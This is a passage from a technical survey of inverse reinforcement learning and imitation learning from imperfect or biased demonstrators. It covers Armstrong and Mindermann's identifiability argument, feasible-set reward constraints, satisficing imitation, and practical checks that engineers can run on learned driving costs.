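Hoang and colleagues tested SPRINQL on simulated robots, using 1,000 recorded steps from an expert, 10,000 from a worse demonstrator and 25,000 from an even worse one. The sets for robot arms were smaller, with 100 expert steps. Across six tasks, SPRINQL averaged 67.7 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores about 100. Copying all the demonstrations without weights scored 13.8, and copying them with SPRINQL's weights scored 15.4, so the weights alone explain little of the improvement. Removing either the matching of demonstrations or the reference penalty made the method worse.

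The worse demonstrators in these experiments were experts with random noise added to their actions, so the quality order was correct and no group had a systematic bias. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs large data sets in which skill levels are well identified. If an organisation ranks people by seniority when some juniors are better, both the reference reward and the weights will favour the wrong behaviour. The algorithm also can't learn from the ranks to penalise a mistake that all groups share, because the mistake doesn't distinguish one group from another.

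### What identities alone can reveal

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these methods, starts with less information. It assumes that each demonstrator mixes optimal and suboptimal behaviour in unknown proportions, and trains a classifier to guess who produced each recorded action. If Ana acts well more often than Ben, the actions that the classifier attributes to Ana are more likely to be good. The method alternates between scoring actions and estimating each person's skill as the share of their actions that score above one half. It then trains an agent to seek high scores and uses the agent's attempts to refine the scoring.

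Knowing who gave each demonstration shows that people differ, but not who is better. The classifier works just as well with the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" swapped, and the program would then learn to imitate Ben's mistakes. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to judge a few actions, and state that one answer is enough to resolve the ambiguity. In simulated control tasks, they report results comparable to training on only the optimal actions, even when every demonstrator acted optimally 5 to 15 per cent of the time.

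The method still works only if the demonstrators differ in skill. If Ana and Ben make the same mistake equally often, the classifier can't use the demonstrator's identity to recognize it as a mistake.

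## Checking whether any weighting can recover the true costs

The recordings may not show whether a shared habit is a mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben both cross a field of uniform grass in a wide curve of 24 cells when a 20-cell route is available. They may want the shortest route but steer badly, or they may steer well and dislike sharp turns. The recorded drives would be the same in both cases, but a robot should take the 20-cell route if Ana and Ben steer badly and the 24-cell route if they dislike sharp turns.

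### The same behaviour from a different goal or a different mistake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function combined with a planning method that turns it into actions. The planning method contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the actions. A reward function and a planning method are compatible with those actions if the method, given that reward function, produces exactly the same actions.

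Every possible goal is compatible with the observed actions under some method, because a method could produce those actions whatever the goal. More data does not help, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Using an earlier result about corrupted rewards, they add that whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, the loss under some compatible goal is at least half the worst possible loss.

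The competing explanations can even be exact opposites. In the poker example, Alice holds a full house, which Bob can beat only if he has the two missing tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have taken his confidence as a sign that he does. Most people would be convinced they knew her goal if they watched her play when she could see Bob's cards, but only because they assume that she acts sensibly on what she sees.

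### Whether simplicity can separate them

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the goal and the planning method. They then construct three explanations that fit perfectly and that nobody would accept:

- The person has no goal, and the method always produces the observed actions.
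- The person gets a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for each observed action and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three are close to the shortest possible explanation. Any program that produces a goal and a method can also produce the behaviour, with a little extra code to apply the method to the goal. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, and each of these three is only a few lines longer than that description.

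Take a sensible explanation of a driver's behaviour and reverse both what the driver wants and whether the driver tends to achieve it. The new explanation also predicts the same behaviour, and the program that expresses it is almost no longer than the original. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot show whether a driver wants short routes and usually finds them, or wants long routes and usually fails to find them.

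Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, and they argue that this depends on human judgements that the behaviour does not contain. This step is the most disputable, because if a brain computes actions from something like a goal, the shortest program for the behaviour may do the same. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones, but not clearly shorter.

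A robot that should do better than its teacher has to identify which part of the teacher's behaviour was the goal, so correct predictions of that behaviour are not enough. The argument therefore matters here even though it also applies to physics. A single law that ignored the starting conditions and listed everything that ever happened would fit all the physical evidence. Physicists can ignore this possibility because they mainly need correct predictions, and such a law would give the same ones as the usual laws combined with starting conditions.

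A more practical reply is that weak assumptions may be enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope. They note that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. The corrections for imperfect demonstrations also contain such assumptions. Balanced weighting treats extra length as a mistake, and IRLEED attributes whatever all drivers have in common to their goal.

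### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planning method itself. They represented it with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns the probability of each action. To reproduce the person's actions, an algorithm can adjust the network if the rewards are known, or the rewards if the network is fixed.

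Their main assumption is that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. This still permits the reversed explanation, so they add one of two further assumptions. In one version, they give the algorithm the person's rewards on 7,000 maps. It learns from these how the person plans, then infers the rewards on another 1,000. In the other, they give it no rewards but assume that the person is close to optimal. The algorithm first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour on 8,000 maps.

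The maps were grids of 14 by 14 cells, with rewards or penalties on seven of them. Of the six simulated demonstrators, one was optimal and five had a bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping into a bad cell. Shah and colleagues also made a noisy version of each. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred rewards, averaged separately over the six original demonstrators and the six noisy ones.

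| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming random mistakes | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planning method was the safer choice when the type of error was unknown, since each fixed assumption did badly on one of the groups. However, the exact planner beat both learned versions for every demonstrator without noise, even when the demonstrator was biased and the planner's assumption was wrong. The network's approximations introduced more error than learning the bias removed, though a better network could change this.

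Without the near-optimal start, the share of the maximum reward fell to 3 per cent or less. The scores may also overstate the accuracy of the inferred rewards, because a planner given only the location of the best cell can go there, stay, and earn nearly the maximum.

### How accurate the model of the human has to be

An engineer who cannot learn a person's biases may still be able to describe them roughly. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much errors in such a description matter. They measure these errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's predictions get worse. Let D be its average over the states the person visits, θ* the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. Their bound is

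‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D.

The bound requires data that would be sufficient to identify θ* if the model of the human were correct. It also requires each action's log probability to curve downwards as the parameters change, with a curvature of at least c.

The bound holds because a wrong model, whatever its parameters, cannot predict the person's choices better than the true probabilities do. Under the wrong model, the true parameters therefore fit at most D worse than the inferred ones. If the two sets of parameters are a distance x apart, the curvature means the true ones must fit at least cx²/2 worse, so cx²/2 cannot exceed D. The printed proof treats one average as a divergence when it need not be one, but this argument gives the same bound if data are plentiful.

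The factor 2/c can be very large. Suppose a driver with an inverse temperature of 0.9 chooses between routes of 20 and 24 cells of grass, and the engineer assumes an inverse temperature of 1. If grass costs 0.5 per cell, the inferred cost is 0.45, and the squared error is about D. If grass costs 2, the inferred cost is 1.8, and the squared error is more than 200 times D. At a cost of 2, the driver takes the long route less than once in a thousand trips and would behave almost identically if grass cost 1.8, so a tiny error in the model shifts the estimate greatly.

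The curvature condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where moving up is the best action if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of moving up has two peaks as the parameter varies, so the bound does not apply.

Without the condition, a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded continuous actions, such as steering angles, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but, only under the true reward, slightly favours tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The intervals can be so narrow that the divergence is negligible, yet the squared error in the reward exceeds half of its maximum. A real person is unlikely to have a bias that matches the recordings so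 precisely.

For particular biases, they also bound D by the size of the bias. These bounds can be too loose to use. For example, with five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 in the model and 0.95 in the person, the limit on D is 300. In simulations with short-sighted or overconfident demonstrators, the reward error stayed small when D was small.

To test a human bias, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated this imitation as the true human. They then inferred the pad's position using models of the player that ranged from a nearly optimal pilot to the imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model approached the imitation.

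This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown parameter, and the series of models was designed to end at the right answer. Engineers improving a model of real drivers do not know which changes will bring it closer to the right answer. Because a systematic bias can make D large, the result is also compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that treating such a bias as random noise can be worse than ignoring the behaviour.

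### Declaring how sub-optimal each demonstrator may be

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, have someone declare a number ε for each demonstrator instead of modelling how people make mistakes. This number is the most by which the demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible behaviour under the true reward. The algorithm keeps every reward function consistent with all of these declarations.

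In terms of costs, each declaration means that the demonstration costs at most ε more than any alternative, which is a linear constraint on the costs. Suppose the cost of a road cell, r, and the cost of a grass cell, g, add up to 1, which fixes the scale. The drivers from the earlier examples then give these constraints:

- The driver who took 30 cells of road instead of 20 of grass, with ε = 0, gives 30r − 20g ≤ 0, so g is at least 0.6.
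- The driver who took 15 cells of grass instead of 40 of road, with ε = 0, gives 15g − 40r ≤ 0, so g is at most 0.73.
- A driver who crossed a field in 24 cells instead of 20, with ε = 3, gives 4g ≤ 3, so g is at most 0.75.

The costs that satisfy all three are those with g between 0.6 and 0.73. The detour has no effect, and a hundred identical detours would have none either. With plain LEARCH, six such detours were enough to outweigh the road driver's choice.

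Large problems have too many alternatives to list, so the algorithm adds a variable for each state that sets an upper limit on the reward the best behaviour could earn from there. This turns the search into a linear program, which standard software can solve. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but cannot enlarge it.

#### When ε is too small

Suppose the true value of g is 0.7, so the detour costs 2.8 more than the direct route. If we declare ε = 2.5, the constraint becomes g ≤ 0.625. The algorithm then returns values between 0.6 and 0.625, which exclude the true value, and gives no sign of an error. If we declare ε = 2, the constraint becomes g ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the road driver's choice. No cost function remains, so we can at least detect the mistake.

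The version for neural networks replaces the constraints with penalties, so if the declarations contradict each other, the result is a compromise between them. The only warning is a penalty that stays above zero.

An ε that is too large is safer but less informative. A good value is hard to choose because the cost of the detour depends on g, which the algorithm is supposed to find. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them gradually while watching the penalties and performance on validation data. In the example above, the penalties would not reveal a problem at ε = 2.5.

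#### The two recovery guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. Both require that the declarations exclude none of the true rewards to be recovered. They measure the remaining error as the largest amount by which the truly best behaviour falls short under any reward still in the set.

One guarantee depends on how close the demonstrators come to the best behaviour. It compares the share of time spent on each action in each state, giving earlier steps more weight. The error is at most

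‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d* contains the shares for the best behaviour and d those for any weighted mixture of demonstrators, with ε averaged using the same weights. For example, if one demonstrator takes the better of two actions 95 per cent of the time and has an ε of 0.05, the error is at most 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

The other guarantee does not need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Take a wrong reward, under which the truly best behaviour falls short by more than δ. A demonstrator's shortfall under this wrong reward is the sum of three amounts:

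- the shortfall of the truly best behaviour under the wrong reward, which is more than δ
- the increase in that behaviour's lead over the demonstrator when a correct reward is replaced by the wrong one
- the demonstrator's shortfall under the correct reward.

If the second amount is positive and the third is at least ε − δ, the sum exceeds ε, and the demonstrator's constraint rules out the wrong reward. If there is such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the error is at most δ. The demonstrators' strengths must therefore vary enough to rule out every wrong reward, and each ε used to rule one out must be almost exact.

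Neither guarantee ensures that the algorithm returns a useful reward. Like the all-zero costs in the first section, a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every declaration and has zero error by this measure. To avoid such answers, Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a known poor policy by the widest margin.

#### Where maximum entropy and ranking can fail

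They prove in Proposition 3.9 that maximum entropy and ranking methods can have a constant error even on data where the closeness guarantee makes the new method's error as small as desired. They do this by constructing an example for each method.

In the maximum entropy example, one good demonstrator almost always takes the better of two actions, while many bad ones always take the worse. If the inverse temperatures are 4 for the good demonstrator and 0.5 for the bad ones, then according to the formula in the proof, 17 bad demonstrators are enough to make the method prefer the worse action by at least half of the largest possible difference in reward. With the feasible-set method, the bad demonstrators have an ε of 1, which imposes no constraint, so adding more of them has no effect.

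This example fixes the inverse temperatures in advance, so it does not cover IRLEED, which estimates them from the data and could learn to give the bad demonstrators no weight.

The ranking example has three actions. The rankings place an optimal demonstrator and two mediocre ones above a bad one, but don't compare the optimal demonstrator with the mediocre ones. The method gives all the reward to the action the mediocre demonstrators prefer. Adding the two missing comparisons would correct this. The proposition therefore shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they would fail on ordinary data.

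#### Results on grids and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that moved the agent elsewhere. In one setting, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second about two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew about all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, and no two knew about the same one. Every demonstrator had an ε of 0.1 and supplied 100 trajectories. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour falls short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps.

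| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results for demonstrators who each knew only one portal are more impressive, because none of them was an expert. But the experiment was designed so that their gaps in knowledge were complementary, which suits a method that combines constraints.

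The language-model experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer called a series of tools, such as "add" or "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The feasible-set method succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than guessing, because its training data contained so many placeholders.

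The feasible-set method also learned from examples of bad answers, in which every tool was a placeholder. The maximum entropy method did not use these examples, so some of the difference may come from the extra information rather than the constraints.

### Aiming for acceptable behaviour

A robot may be able to satisfy its demonstrators without knowing their costs. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) start from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best one. They assume that a demonstrator considers a path acceptable if its cost is below some threshold. Both the cost function and the threshold are unknown and may vary between demonstrations.

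If the robot's path has a total no higher than the demonstration's on every cost feature, it costs no more under any positive weights, so the demonstrator should accept it. The method therefore trains the robot to reduce a quantity called subdominance. For each feature k, this is

max(0, α_k[f_k(robot) − f_k(demonstration)] + 1),

where f_k is the total for that feature and α_k sets the margin. Subdominance adds these amounts over the features and averages over the demonstrations. It reaches zero when the robot beats every demonstration by the margin on every feature.

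The driver who crossed 24 cells of grass and 2 of mud could have crossed only 20 of grass and 1 of mud. With both α set to 1, the shorter route has a subdominance of zero, so the robot takes it without having to decide whether mud is worse than grass, a comparison that balanced weighting got wrong. For the driver who took 30 cells of road, copying the driver has a subdominance of 2, while crossing 20 cells of grass instead has a subdominance of 21, so the robot stays on the road.

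There is also a guarantee for new demonstrations. If the robot fails to beat 20 of 100 training demonstrations by the margin on at least one feature, its behaviour should be acceptable for at least 80 per cent of new ones on average. The guarantee holds only if the demonstrations are independent and come from the same distribution as the new ones, training finds the minimum, and the achievable feature totals form a convex set.

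Shah and colleagues tested several versions of the method on five simulated control tasks. On the spacecraft-landing task, the main version beat held-out demonstrations on every feature about as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, and the best version did so more than twice as often. T-REX almost never did so on any task, because it tended to improve some features while worsening others. But on the hopping-robot task, a method that imitates demonstrations by trying to fool a classifier scored 6.40 for acceptability, against 1.63 for the main version, and a form of T-REX earned a higher true return.

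With demonstrations from inexperienced human players of the landing game, the main version of the new method scored 193, compared with 173 for the players. The only other method with a positive score was a variant of the new method that focuses on the best parts of each demonstration. It scored 6, so that focus did not help with human data.

The method produces a policy rather than a cost map, so it cannot supply costs to an ordinary planner on a new site. It also depends on the right features. If the features include only terrain types, the 20-cell route beats Ana's wide curve on every feature, and the robot will take that route even if Ana dislikes sharp turns.

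### Checks when nobody knows the true costs

The usual test is to predict choices that the algorithm has not seen. The 2019 experiments of Shah and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They tested whether the learned rewards and planning methods could predict a demonstrator's actions on grids with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
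|---|---|---|
| Learned network, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned network, no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted actions best recovered almost none of the reward, earning the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve demonstrators. This suggests that the network had learned to predict actions while largely ignoring the rewards. Several actions are often equally good, so the exact planner's low accuracy is less worrying than it looks.

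Engineers should therefore test the cost function separately from the model of the human, by giving the learned costs to an ordinary planner and inspecting its routes. They should also exclude some drivers from the training data entirely and test on their drives, so that habits learned from a driver in training cannot improve the test score.

New maps are most useful when the competing explanations predict different choices on them. If a driver always passes an obstacle on the left, the engineer can mirror the course. The driver will now pass on the right if they were avoiding rough ground that was originally on the right, but will still pass on the left if they have a habit of turning left. Mirroring the course would not help the engineer explain Ana's wide curve, because a dislike of sharp turns and poor steering both predict the same curve in reverse.

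It also helps to repeat the training with different weights and check whether the planned routes change. An engineer can compare plain and balanced updates, vary the assumed inverse temperatures or ε, and leave out one driver at a time. Suppose the results all put the cost of grass between 1.5 and 2.67 times the cost of road. With any of these costs, the robot should drive over 12 cells of road to avoid 10 of grass, but it should not drive over 30. The results differ on whether it should drive over 20, so a demonstration of that choice would be particularly informative.

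The engineer can learn about habits that all the drivers share by asking them. Showing Ana the 20-cell route and asking whether she would have preferred it provides evidence missing from her recorded drives. Her answer also needs careful interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

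Asking drivers to compare two specific routes is probably more reliable than asking what they value in general. The engineer can ask about the same pair again later with the order reversed, and can also include drivers who have never driven the course. If Ana's answer changes, the engineer can let her drive both routes before asking again.
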